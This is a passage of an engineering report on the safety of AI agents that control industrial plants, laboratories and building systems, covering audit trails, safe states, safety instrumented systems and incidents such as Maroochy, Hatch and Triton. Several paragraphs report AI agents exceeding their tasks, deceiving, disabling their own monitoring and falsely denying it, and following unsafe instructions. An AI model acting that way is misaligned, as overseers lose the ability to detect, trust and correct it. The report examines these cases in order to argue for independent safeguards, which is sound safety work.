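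Idaho National Laboratory reports that the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply. Neither its account nor the standard case study, Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, gives a total number of faults. Abrams and Weiss count at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April on which a man drove around the area sending radio commands to the equipment.

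The control system was new, so staff first blamed installation errors. The contractor, Hunter Watertech, reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself. The engineers had little evidence because nothing was logging the radio traffic.

In early February, Hunter Watertech installed a program that recorded every message on the radio network. Its investigator found that the messages disrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He visited the station and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number to 3, so that any later message from "station 14" would be false. By 16 March, the engineers had confirmed that a person was causing the faults. They needed the visit as well as the log, because the log recorded only the messages and their sender addresses,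 which could be faked.

The main spill happened ten days later, on 26 March, when a pumping station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss quote an environmental official who said that marine life died and the creek turned black.

Police caught the man responsible, a former site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, on 23 April, four weeks after the spill. About an hour earlier, someone had disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. It is unclear how much the log helped police find him, because Abrams and Weiss describe the arrest in one place as a chance traffic stop and in another as the stop of a suspect already under surveillance.

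The log revealed sabotage after about seven weeks of faults. The worst of the harm came later, and the arrest came only after that. The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, cleanup, monitoring and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

At the trial, the court needed witnesses to distinguish the sabotage from the repairs because the log showed identical messages for both. The defence pointed to matching messages sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004, of which the prosecution attributed only those from 004 to the defendant. The defence argued that if the others had an innocent cause, the messages in the charges might too. Two engineers testified that the messages from 000 and 099 came from people trying to repair the damage.

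### What an AI agent's audit trail should contain

An AI agent that shares an account with plant staff would create the same ambiguity. If it lowers a pump's speed through an operator's login, the log will record the change as the operator's. If the operator then notices a problem and changes the speed again, the log will show one person making two contradictory changes. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners therefore recommends logging timestamped inputs and outputs along with an identity for the AI system distinct from those of people and other machines.

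For an agent based on a language model, the inputs would include its instructions, sensor readings and the results of earlier tool calls. These are often enough to locate a mistake. An engineer could trace the missing minus sign in Hofmann and colleagues' tests to the model rather than the controller by comparing the logged request with the tool call. If a log showed a correct tool call based on a false temperature reading, the engineer would know to check the sensor.

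The agencies' example of an audit trail is for a system that reads plant data and recommends maintenance but cannot send commands. Inputs and outputs cover most of what such a system does. When an agent operates equipment, a log of its outputs records the commands but not their physical effects. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies advise training staff to check an AI system's output by other means, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Those checks could provide evidence of the physical result, but the agencies do not list them as part of the audit trail.

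Finding out why a model made a mistake is harder than finding out that it did. The agencies acknowledge that tracing or explaining an AI system's decisions can be difficult, even though regulators may require an audit trail of them. Language models usually include some randomness, so rerunning one on the logged inputs may produce a different output. Some tools try to explain models' decisions, but the agencies call it an open question whether these are good enough for OT. Not knowing the cause makes it harder to prevent a repeat. An engineer can replace a faulty sensor, but if no one knows why a model left out a minus sign, it could do so again at any time.

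Asking the agent what it did does not solve the problem, because the agent may deceive. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents exceeded their tasks, includes 25 that also involved deception. None of these agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case had it been in use. In a later case, from October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

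### What people can do with a log

A good log is most useful after an incident, when it helps investigators establish the order of events, as the radio log did at Maroochy, and can help a court decide who was responsible. The start-up and shut-down times of the laptop in the defendant's car were consistent with the attack times in the investigator's log. The jury convicted him on 30 counts, and he received a two-year prison sentence. According to Queensland Judgments, an appeal court set aside six of the convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place.

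Logs can also help engineers improve a system. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge of Maroochy's water and sewage at the time, recommended that SCADA systems record every command and every access to a device, especially from remote sites. But records are only useful if people interpret them correctly. After the first shutdown in the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety system, engineers blamed an equipment fault, and the attackers kept their access.

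A log can limit harm during an event only if somebody reads it in time. NIST allows operators to review the logs of lower-risk, isolated systems by hand and less often. With one review a day, a wrong setpoint would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 hours at worst. At Oldsmar, officials estimated that the overdosed water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach the drinking supply, so in the worst case a daily review would have come too late.

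CISA and its partners suggest detecting unusual behaviour automatically and showing the results on the screens that operators already use. They still advise caution with AI systems that directly influence equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

At Maroochy, prompt attention to the log did not prevent an overflow. On 16 March, the investigator saw the false messages as they arrived and altered his program to exclude them. This worked until the intruder briefly shut the investigator's computer out of the network, and the false messages continued from another address. The central computer could no longer control the pumps properly. The council sent workers to operate them by hand, but the overflow still happened.

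## Stopping, safe states and independent safety systems

When an alarm or a log shows that an agent is making a mistake, the obvious response is to stop the agent. In software, this usually limits the damage, because a half-edited file stays as it is until someone returns to it. But Khan found that some tool calls can still take effect after a user cancels a run.

A physical process continues after the agent is stopped. The tank in the preview example is 2.4 metres tall, and its level rises by 10 centimetres a minute while the inlet is open and the pump is running. Suppose an agent opens the inlet when the level is 1 metre and intends to close it ten minutes later. After five minutes, an operator sees something odd in the log and stops the agent. Nothing closes the inlet, so the tank overflows nine minutes later. Letting the agent finish would have been safer, because it would have closed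 the inlet when the level reached 2 metres.

Some equipment stays dangerous after it has shut down. When control rods enter a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction stops within seconds, but the radioactive material it has produced keeps giving off heat. By a standard approximation, this decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 30 megawatts, so it needs continued cooling. Other equipment is dangerous to stop because people depend on it. Patients in a hospital ward need the air that the ventilation supplies, so stopping the fans would harm them.

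### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a process alone without it causing harm. Engineers choose one for each process. For a gas burner, it is usually a closed fuel valve. For a vessel that may overheat, it is an open cooling valve. For a hospital ward's ventilation, it is running fans, which is one reason hospitals have backup power. Many industrial valves contain a spring that moves them to the chosen position if they lose power or air pressure. A controller's setpoint, however, does not change when the agent that set it stops, so the controller keeps working towards that value.

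Moving one piece of equipment to its usual safe position can endanger the system around it. Closing a valve often makes a pipe safer, but at Bellingham it raised the pressure because fuel was still flowing towards the valve. A safe state for that pipeline had to cover both the pumps and the valve.

A safe state may also need continuing work. In February 2026, operators at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia quickly shut down one of its reactors because some equipment was not responding as expected. The reactor was starting up and had reached only 1 per cent power, but the operators still had to maintain its water level afterwards, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026).

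### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds. It can be a physical device or a fixed rule in software. A microwave oven has one that stops it from running with the door open. In a plant, an interlock might prevent a pump from starting until the valve that feeds it is open. This would protect the pump in the earlier approval example, where an agent starts it while a person is still considering the request to open the valve. The interlock would block the start command regardless of who sent it or why.

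How well a safety rule is protected from an agent depends on where the rule is stored. If it is part of the ordinary program on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an agent that can rewrite the program can delete the rule by mistake. A switch that physically cuts a pump's power is much harder for software to remove.

An interlock only blocks actions, but someone or something has to act to stop the tank overflowing. A safety instrumented system can do this, using separate sensors, logic and actuators whose only task is to bring a process to a safe state. Purdue cyberTAP's *the triton malware attack* explains that plants keep these systems ready for when a process becomes unsafe, rather than using them day to day. The tank could have a separate level switch at 2.2 metres that closes a separate valve on the inlet pipe. The liquid would reach the switch seven minutes after the operator stopped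 the agent, and the valve would close.

The safety system is separate from the control system because a fault in a shared part can disable both. Suppose a tank's normal level control fails once every ten years, and its safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both systems use the same level gauge, and a faulty gauge causes one in ten of the control failures. In those cases the safety system gets the same false reading and does nothing, which raises the overflow rate to about once in 92 years.

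At Texas City, a safety system that shared the tower's misleading level gauge would have had no reason to act.

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies the principle to AI. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, expects AI to gain more authority over hazardous plants and doesn't object to it optimising them within limits. But process safety is based on the assumption that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, and he sees no reason to exempt AI. He argues that an AI system should never be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, or suppress or bypass a safety function. This separation would still be needed if the model behaved better, because even a well-behaved model can act on a false reading.

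### Safety integrity levels

A separate safety system can also fail. At Texas City, the separate high-level alarm did not sound. Safety equipment sits idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the equipment is needed.

The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore rate each safety function by its average probability of failing when the process needs it. The ratings are safety integrity levels (SILs). These ranges apply to functions that the process needs no more than once a year:

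| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Exida allows a 90 per cent success rate for a well-prepared operator. That is a failure probability of 0.1, which only just reaches the weakest level.

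For a single device, engineers can estimate the probability from two numbers, the rate λ of dangerous failures that nobody would notice and the time *T* between tests:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × *T* / 2

Just after a test, the device is known to work, so the probability that it has failed is close to zero. That probability then rises steadily to about λ × *T* just before the next test, and the average is half of that. For a shut-off valve with 0.000002 such failures an hour, tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or about 1 in 114, which is within level 2.

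The result depends as much on the testing as on the valve. If the plant tests the valve every two years, the average doubles to 0.0175 and the valve falls to level 1. The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault, but the relief-valve tests at Bellingham could not do this. If yearly tests find 80 per cent of a valve's faults and the others build up for ten years, the average over that period is about 0.025, which is also in level 1.

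A safety function usually needs a sensor, some logic and a valve, and all of them have to work. If the sensor were as reliable as the valve in the example, the two together would have an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.0175, before counting the logic. Meeting the numerical range for a safety integrity level is not enough to claim that level, because the standards also set requirements for design and fault tolerance.

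A safety function's rating does not measure how often a plant will need the function, and an agent could change that frequency. A process that needs the valve above once in ten years would have an accident about once in 1,140 years. If an agent ran the process closer to its limits, so that it needed the valve once a year, an accident would happen about once in 114 years, even though the safety system was just as good. Joo and Kim's agents learned some of their limits by having commands rejected. That was harmless with their software checks, but a plant could not let an agent learn a safety system's limits this way.

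### Hatch: an office computer and a reactor trip

On 7 March 2008, a reactor at the Hatch plant tripped from full power after an engineer updated a computer on the business network that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. Krebs (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reports that the update was meant to synchronize data between the two systems. When the updated computer rebooted, it also reset the data on the control system.

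Krebs wrote that the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water. The plant's notice, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), describes a real drop. The reactor lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that boils away, and shut down automatically when the level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Emergency pumps started when the level reached 35 inches below zero, and they restored it after it had fallen to about 60 inches below zero. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water still covered it at the lowest point.

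The notice is better evidence on this point because it gives specific levels and describes how the emergency pumps responded to them. The plant filed it within hours, while still investigating, so it neither confirms nor rules out the software update as the cause. Both accounts could be true if the reset disrupted the equipment that supplied the water.

If the reading had been false, the trip would have been unnecessary. According to the official account, water really was lost, so the trip was essential and the safety system worked as intended. Because the system measured the water level, it could respond without any information about the update.

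The plant also needed further work after the trip. One of the emergency pumps delivered an unsteady flow until operators took manual control of it. After the water level recovered, the plant still had to remove decay heat by sending steam to the condenser. According to Krebs, updating an office computer led to a 48-hour shutdown.

An agent could easily make the same mistake, because the update looked like ordinary IT work. The engineer did not know that it would synchronise the two systems or that rebooting one would reset the other. Other technicians knew that computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions, but the company had not yet corrected this. Limiting an agent to the business network would not have prevented the trip. After the incident, engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

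### Triton: a compromised safety system

Safety integrity level calculations account for random equipment failures, but not for deliberate changes to the safety system. Attackers tried to make such changes at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, using malware known as Triton or Trisis.

In June, one safety controller stopped and caused an outage, which staff treated as an equipment fault. In August, six controllers shut down, and investigators found the malicious software. Each outage lasted about a week, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The main public account comes from Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the August shutdown. He called the June investigation a missed opportunity because it examined the machinery but did not look into a possible attack.

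Gutmanis and the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, disagree about what happened in June. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says Schneider took logs from the controller and wrongly diagnosed a mechanical failure. Schneider says it was not on site, and that the plant removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory. Disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could check only whether they worked. It found no fault and returned them.

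On either account, the plant restarted before anyone had established why the controller had stopped. The attackers stayed in the network for another two months. In Schneider's version, a normal repair step destroyed evidence about the cause, as the factory resets did at the Polish heat and power plant.

The safety system still protected the plant in one respect. According to the *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a controller started a safe shutdown when a check of its own code failed. Stopping the process is the sensible default because a controller that cannot verify its program may be unable to protect anything. Gutmanis thinks the attackers probably did not intend to cause the shutdowns, which suggests that the plant was also lucky. The controllers managed burners, among other things, and he said the worst outcome could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

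A compromised safety system could cause an explosion only if the process also became dangerous and relief valves and other protection failed, as a contributor to a system-safety mailing list pointed out in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*. A relief valve opens under pressure without software. But the plant had restarted after the second incident while responders were still dealing with the malware. Gutmanis recalled, in a remark that WaterISAC published, "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems."

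Gutmanis said a poorly configured boundary let the attackers move from the plant's business network to its control network, although the separation had looked adequate on paper. Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* reports that someone had also left the safety equipment in "program" mode, in which it accepts changes. Hatch likewise had a connection that the engineer did not understand. Anyone relying on a safety system to contain an agent's mistakes would therefore need to test whether the agent's computer can reach that system, not just check the network diagram.

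### Foreseen hazards, false trips and bypasses

Safety systems can handle an unexpected cause if engineers predicted its effect. At Hatch, it was enough that engineers had planned for low water. They could not have set a trip for a danger they had not thought of or could not measure. A level switch will stop a tank from overflowing, but it will not stop an agent from filling the tank with the wrong liquid or while a contractor is inside.

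Combinations of changes are difficult for the same reason. Koelemij warns that an AI system could make a series of small changes, each plausible, that together leave the plant much closer to a hazardous condition. It might raise a temperature slightly, postpone maintenance and lower an alarm's priority. Fixed limits on each setting would allow all three. A trip on the final temperature or pressure would still work, but operators would have less time to deal with the problem before the trip.

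Trips are expensive, and sensors sometimes cause them when there is no danger. Adding a second sensor that can trip the plant on its own makes a missed danger less likely but roughly doubles the number of false trips. Plants therefore often fit three sensors and trip when at least two signal danger. This arrangement tolerates one stuck sensor or one false alarm, but not every combination of faults. Restarting is also dangerous, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up.

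The cost of stopping gives people a reason to keep going for too long, as staff did at Milford Haven. An agent whose instructions reward steady production could make the same mistake, which is another reason to keep the decision to trip outside its control.

Staff also sometimes need to switch protection off. A technician testing a level sensor doesn't want to stop the plant each time the sensor reads high. A pump with a low-flow trip could never start if the trip were already active, because there is no flow until the pump runs. Such bypasses are common in industry, but someone may forget to remove one, or leave it in place because the trip has been a nuisance. Good practice is to record each bypass, limit how long it lasts and arrange other protection in the meantime.

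A safety function will fail every time it is needed while it is bypassed, so its calculated probability of failure no longer applies. If a plant bypasses the valve in the earlier example for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours, this adds 0.01 to the valve's average probability of failure. The total is then about 0.019, which is twice as high and in level 1. An agent may treat a bypass as just another setting to change so that it can finish a task. OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring software while carrying out routine instructions, so giving an agent no means of changing bypasses would be a stronger safeguard than a written rule against it.

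### An agent that resets live equipment

The systems described so far stop a process according to fixed rules. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm let a trained program decide when to interrupt a process. Their agent, which is not a language model, defends an industrial network against intruders by resetting equipment. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions many times and learns which ones lead to lower penalties.

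The simulated test network had three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent received six counts of data packets crossing parts of the network. It then either did nothing or reset one computer, one tank's process, or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address, which removes an intruder's access but can interrupt operation.

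Le and Stadler set a penalty of 10 points for each 30-second period in which an intruder had corrupted a tank's process. The penalty was 3 points for resetting a process, 2 for resetting a computer, and 12 for resetting everything. With these values, resetting a tank's process lowers the expected total penalty within one period if the chance of tampering is above 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, seven such resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. That may be reasonable for a small water tank, but not for a plant where each interruption loses two days of output.

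The team ran the network for 14 days and recorded 40,000 periods to learn what attacks look like in the packet counts. They used these records to build a faster simulation for training. They returned each trained agent to the emulated network and tested it 20 times against each of three attackers. One attacker attacked the tanks as quickly as possible, another explored the network first, and the third avoided equipment that the defender had recently reset.

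The best version continually updated 500 guesses about how far the intruder had got. Its penalties were close to those of an idealised agent that could see everything, and lower than those of versions that used only the raw counts. It did somewhat worse on the emulated network than in the training simulation.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves. Real defenders seldom have such a model, which is a reason to discount the agent's success. Le and Stadler also did not study how well the agent would cope with other networks or kinds of attack.

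The larger gap for physical equipment is that the model leaves out the physical effects of a reset. It represents each tank as either normal or corrupted, with no water level, and a reset makes a corrupted tank normal at once. In the tank from the earlier examples, a reset that stopped the outlet pump but left the inlet open would make the level rise by 25 centimetres a minute instead of 10. The emulation could show that the controller was running again, but the reset might already have caused the overflow that the agent was supposed to prevent.

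Le and Stadler acknowledge that real actions take time and that they have not yet considered operational safety. They plan to test the method on industrial equipment with a partner and to add safety constraints. A sensible constraint would allow a reset only when the process can tolerate the interruption, so the agent would need data about the tank as well as the network.

### Running the plant by hand

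If the control system is down or nobody trusts it, the remaining option is for people to operate the equipment manually. The Ukrainian power companies did this for more than two months after the 2015 attack. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites this figure from an industry coalition's report.

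The SANS Institute also found that 61 per cent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate by hand without their usual control system, while 39 per cent could not or were unsure. Passing such a test is easier than sustaining manual operation, because a facility could pass in an afternoon and still not have enough staff to continue for three days.

Forty-eight hours is also short compared with many recoveries. In a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, the SANS Institute (2025) found that almost one in five incidents took more than a month to fix fully. Plants may get their controls back well before the last repair, but the finding suggests that some would need to operate manually for far more than two days.

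Staffing is one likely reason. Keeping one person at a valve around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Maroochy Shire had 142 pumping stations, so staffing all of them constantly would have taken about 600 people. A utility can instead send a few workers from station to station, but then each station runs unattended for most of the day.

People also need equipment they can operate without the network, such as a valve with a handwheel and a nearby gauge that is easier to read than the dirty sight glass at Texas City. They also need practice, which they will get less of if an agent does the routine work. A plant that plans to rely on its staff when an agent fails would have to let them run the process regularly while the agent is still working.

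## Automated laboratories and building systems

Software already runs laboratories and buildings for long periods without a human operator. A laboratory robot that adds the wrong liquid to a sample usually ruins it. An office thermostat set too high does little harm before someone turns it down, but the same network may also control smoke fans and door locks, and a wrong setting on those can kill people within minutes.

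### From a plan to robot instructions

Many automated laboratories use plates with 96 or 384 small wells, each serving as a separate test tube. A liquid-handling robot moves measured volumes between wells. Its program has to specify every volume, source and destination, and a language model can write that program.

An early example was Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. It used GPT-4 to search the web, consult equipment manuals, do calculations and send code to a robot, though people still moved the plates by hand. When the team asked for two well-known types of reaction, Coscientist looked up the conditions, chose from the available chemicals, worked out the volumes and wrote a program. The program used a wrong command name for the heater, so Coscientist checked the manual and corrected it. The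 corrected program ran, and both reactions gave the intended product.

Coscientist also wrote code for a cloud laboratory, which customers operate remotely. The code ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. Software can detect a wrong command name, but this problem showed up only in the measurement.

Experiments had become much larger by 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein with cell extract instead of living cells. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein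 synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, which apparently include runs outside the six rounds.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, and GPT-5 only specified how much of each ingredient went into each well. GPT-5 could therefore propose a useless mixture, but it could not make a robot arm collide with something. Before a run, software checked the plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats, and whether each ingredient was available in a permitted volume. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed these checks.

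People prepared the ingredients, loaded them and removed the used plates. They also solved physical problems that no change to the design could fix. On some early plates, results from identical wells varied by more than 40 per cent of their average. This problem appeared in GPT-5's notes, and staff diluted some ingredients and replaced or adjusted others that were settling out of solution. The variation on a typical plate fell to 17 per cent.

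### Approving a whole campaign

Two systems from Toronto, both published in November 2026, give the agent more to do. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to build a digital twin of a laboratory, write robot programs and run them. In the main experiment, a person approved the plan, and the agent then prepared a 96-well plate of tiny light-emitting crystals. The agent tested the 236-command mixing program in the robot maker's simulator, and the system then stored a digital fingerprint of the reviewed file so that it could reject any later change.

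During the run, the software recorded the equipment's state before each mixing command and confirmed afterwards that nothing was still moving. People could stop the whole experiment from a separate control. The robot arm also stopped by itself if its force sensors detected unexpected contact.

The second system chooses which samples to measure. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent operate an instrument that identifies chemicals in a sample. A researcher approved the campaign once, including the measurement method, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections into the instrument, and had to switch on the agent's access separately. The agent could then work without further approval. At one point it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results over almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

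The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one the agent made before the researcher had switched on its access. However, a change to the injection limit bypassed the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record.

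The change did no harm, and the agent finished with exactly 20 injections, which the old limit allowed. But any software with write access to such a record could change a limit that a person had approved. The fingerprint that Bai and colleagues used would reveal a change to the program file, but a limit stored elsewhere would need its own protection.

### Why a run cannot be rolled back

A wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Even a harmless mistake uses up the materials in the sample well. The robot cannot separate two mixed liquids by reversing its program, and if they have reacted, the original substances may no longer exist.

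Two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious design errors that Smith and colleagues discovered only after running the plates. In one, GPT-5 had tried to reduce a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received more liquid than intended. In the other, a unit-conversion error produced a design with only two ingredients, both sugars, and the wells made no protein. Each plate normally uses almost 2 millilitres of cell extract, with 5 microlitres in each of its 384 wells. Cell extract and DNA make up most of the cost of these mixtures.

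Two bad plates in 480 is a very low rate, though it includes only the flaws that people noticed. The team changed the software check to prevent the first error from happening again, but this could not recover the material in the first bad plate.

Ginkgo could easily repeat a run because the laboratory could make more of everything, which would not be possible with a one-off sample such as a patient's tissue. Liu and colleagues' agent could inject the same well again when a result looked wrong, because each measurement used only part of the sample. It correctly identified two wells where the sample had apparently failed to transfer.

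Stopping halfway can also ruin a run. Suppose a robot is adding a liquid that starts a reaction, one well at a time, and someone stops it after 48 of 96 wells. The first 48 reactions continue during the pause. If the robot resumes an hour later, those wells will have had an extra hour to react and will not be comparable with the rest, even if the robot has a correct record of which wells it filled.

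The products can also be dangerous. A mistake might produce a toxic gas, and even an unwanted liquid needs safe disposal.

### Small trials as a partial preview

A laboratory can often try an idea on a small amount of material before the full run. Unlike a simulation, a small trial can reveal reactions that nobody has modelled. It uses up material, but much less than the full run would.

Smith and colleagues screened thousands of mixtures in 384-well plates and retested promising ones in 2-millilitre tubes. All six of their top mixtures made more protein in tubes than the best published method, so the plates helped narrow the choice. But the plate results were a poor guide to the order of those six. The mixture that made the least protein in the plate, 0.29 grams per litre, tied for first in the tubes with 3.04, while the one that made the most in the plate, 0.78, came fifth in the tubes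 with 2.77.

Some of that difference may be chance, because the highest plate result varied a lot between repeats. The shape of the container also matters. Every reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres, but the tubes gave it more surface area, which probably let in more oxygen.

Increasing the volume can introduce a hazard that the trial did not have. A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid but loses it through the surface. Scaling up from 1 millilitre to 1 litre in a container of the same shape makes each dimension 10 times as large. The volume, and therefore the heat produced, rises 1,000-fold, but the surface grows only 100-fold, so each square centimetre has to remove 10 times as much heat. A mixture that became slightly warm in the trial could overheat in the larger vessel.

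A trial can also test the equipment without running the reaction. On a system that pumps liquid through tubes, Bai and colleagues' agent used measurements from earlier runs to predict when liquid would arrive. The team used plain solvent and left the reactor's lamp off. In one test with a planned 45-second pause, the agent predicted that the liquid would take 94.60 seconds to pass the outlet, and it took 94.48. The result is good evidence that the agent had an accurate model of the pumps and tubing, but the test could not reveal an unexpected reaction.

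### What models know about laboratory safety

Software can more easily check whether a robot has enough liquid than whether an experiment is safe. *Safe-SDL* (2026) warns that language models can write correctly formatted protocols that are physically dangerous, and that traditional laboratory safety assumes someone is present to notice problems and intervene.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. In the scenarios, where models had to list the hazards themselves, none scored above 70 per cent. Models averaged 70 per cent on naming common hazards but only 53 per cent on predicting how someone might carry out the work improperly, a weakness that matters for an agent that will carry out the work itself.

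The scores partly reflected how much a model wrote, because a longer list of hazards has more chances to include the expected answers. GPT-4o-mini came first in hazard identification with 68 per cent, but GPT-4o overtook it when Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably know much more. However, the benchmark *LABSHIELD* (2026) still found significant deficiencies in how models interpret complex laboratory risks. Knowledge may also not predict performance well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which doing well on questions about a scientific field did not reliably mean competence in the laboratory.

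A model may also carry out a dangerous action even when it can identify the danger. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. They conclude that protective limits must not depend on the model refusing.

Several laboratory systems therefore check each action with separate software. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes software that checks whether a command is complete, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, it stops a robot arm that is still holding a test tube from picking up a pH meter. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) simulates each run beforehand and rejects runs with overfilled containers, likely collisions, or chemicals known to react dangerously together. But a chemical check would miss a dangerous mixture caused by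 someone putting the wrong bottle in the rack.

### Detecting collisions and failed steps

Bai and colleagues' collision checks cover only objects in the digital twin, so they would miss a stool that someone had just left in the robot's path. The force sensors can stop the arm after it touches the stool, but they would not detect a liquid spreading across the bench. Bai and colleagues also found that some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether a step had worked.

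Cameras could fill some of these gaps. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 20,000 robot operations in chemistry laboratories, including failures such as dropped objects, missed steps and hazardous mixtures. They trained a model to recognise failures from images. It was 91 per cent accurate at judging whether an operation had failed, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-5.4, which had no such training. A simulated robot completed 4 to 16 percentage points more of its tasks when the trained model supervised it.

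The 91 per cent accuracy is for simulated laboratories of the kind the model had seen in training, so it may do worse in a real one. Even at the same accuracy, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 operations fail, and the model is right 91 per cent of the time about both failures and successes. It would catch about 18 of the failures but also raise about 88 false alarms. A technician would investigate almost five false alarms for each real failure caught, and might start to ignore the alarms.

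A robot can also do every step correctly and still make the wrong substance. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) suggests that verifying outcomes will limit laboratories more than handling objects will. Its example is the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that, by a corrected count, made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. Other researchers later disputed whether the products were new and whether the automated analysis had identified them correctly.

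### Data centre cooling: from advice to direct control

Data centre cooling is an older example of AI controlling building equipment directly. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended how to cool Google's data centres more efficiently. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version was controlling the cooling itself. According to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, feedback from the operators led to the change.

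According to Cooling Post, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. These predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system chooses the combination that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. It sends those settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before applying them.

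The cloud and local checks can catch different problems. The cloud check rejects settings that look unsafe based on its latest readings. If a pump fails a minute after those readings, the cloud check may not detect the failure until the next set arrives, but the local system can detect it before then.

ITOps Times reports that the system has eight safety mechanisms and that operators continue to supervise it. The cloud software discards actions if its predictions of their effects are too uncertain. Operators can take over at any time, and the cooling then continues under the rules that the data centre used before.

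The system has a narrower role than an agent built on a language model because it only chooses among cooling settings and does not write programs or change its own access. Joo and Kim's language-model agents had similarly narrow authority over the air-handling plant they controlled.

According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), Google's system remains the industry's most visible use of machine learning in data centre operations and has reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. That figure covers a programme that began with recommendations, so it does not show how much direct control added to the saving.

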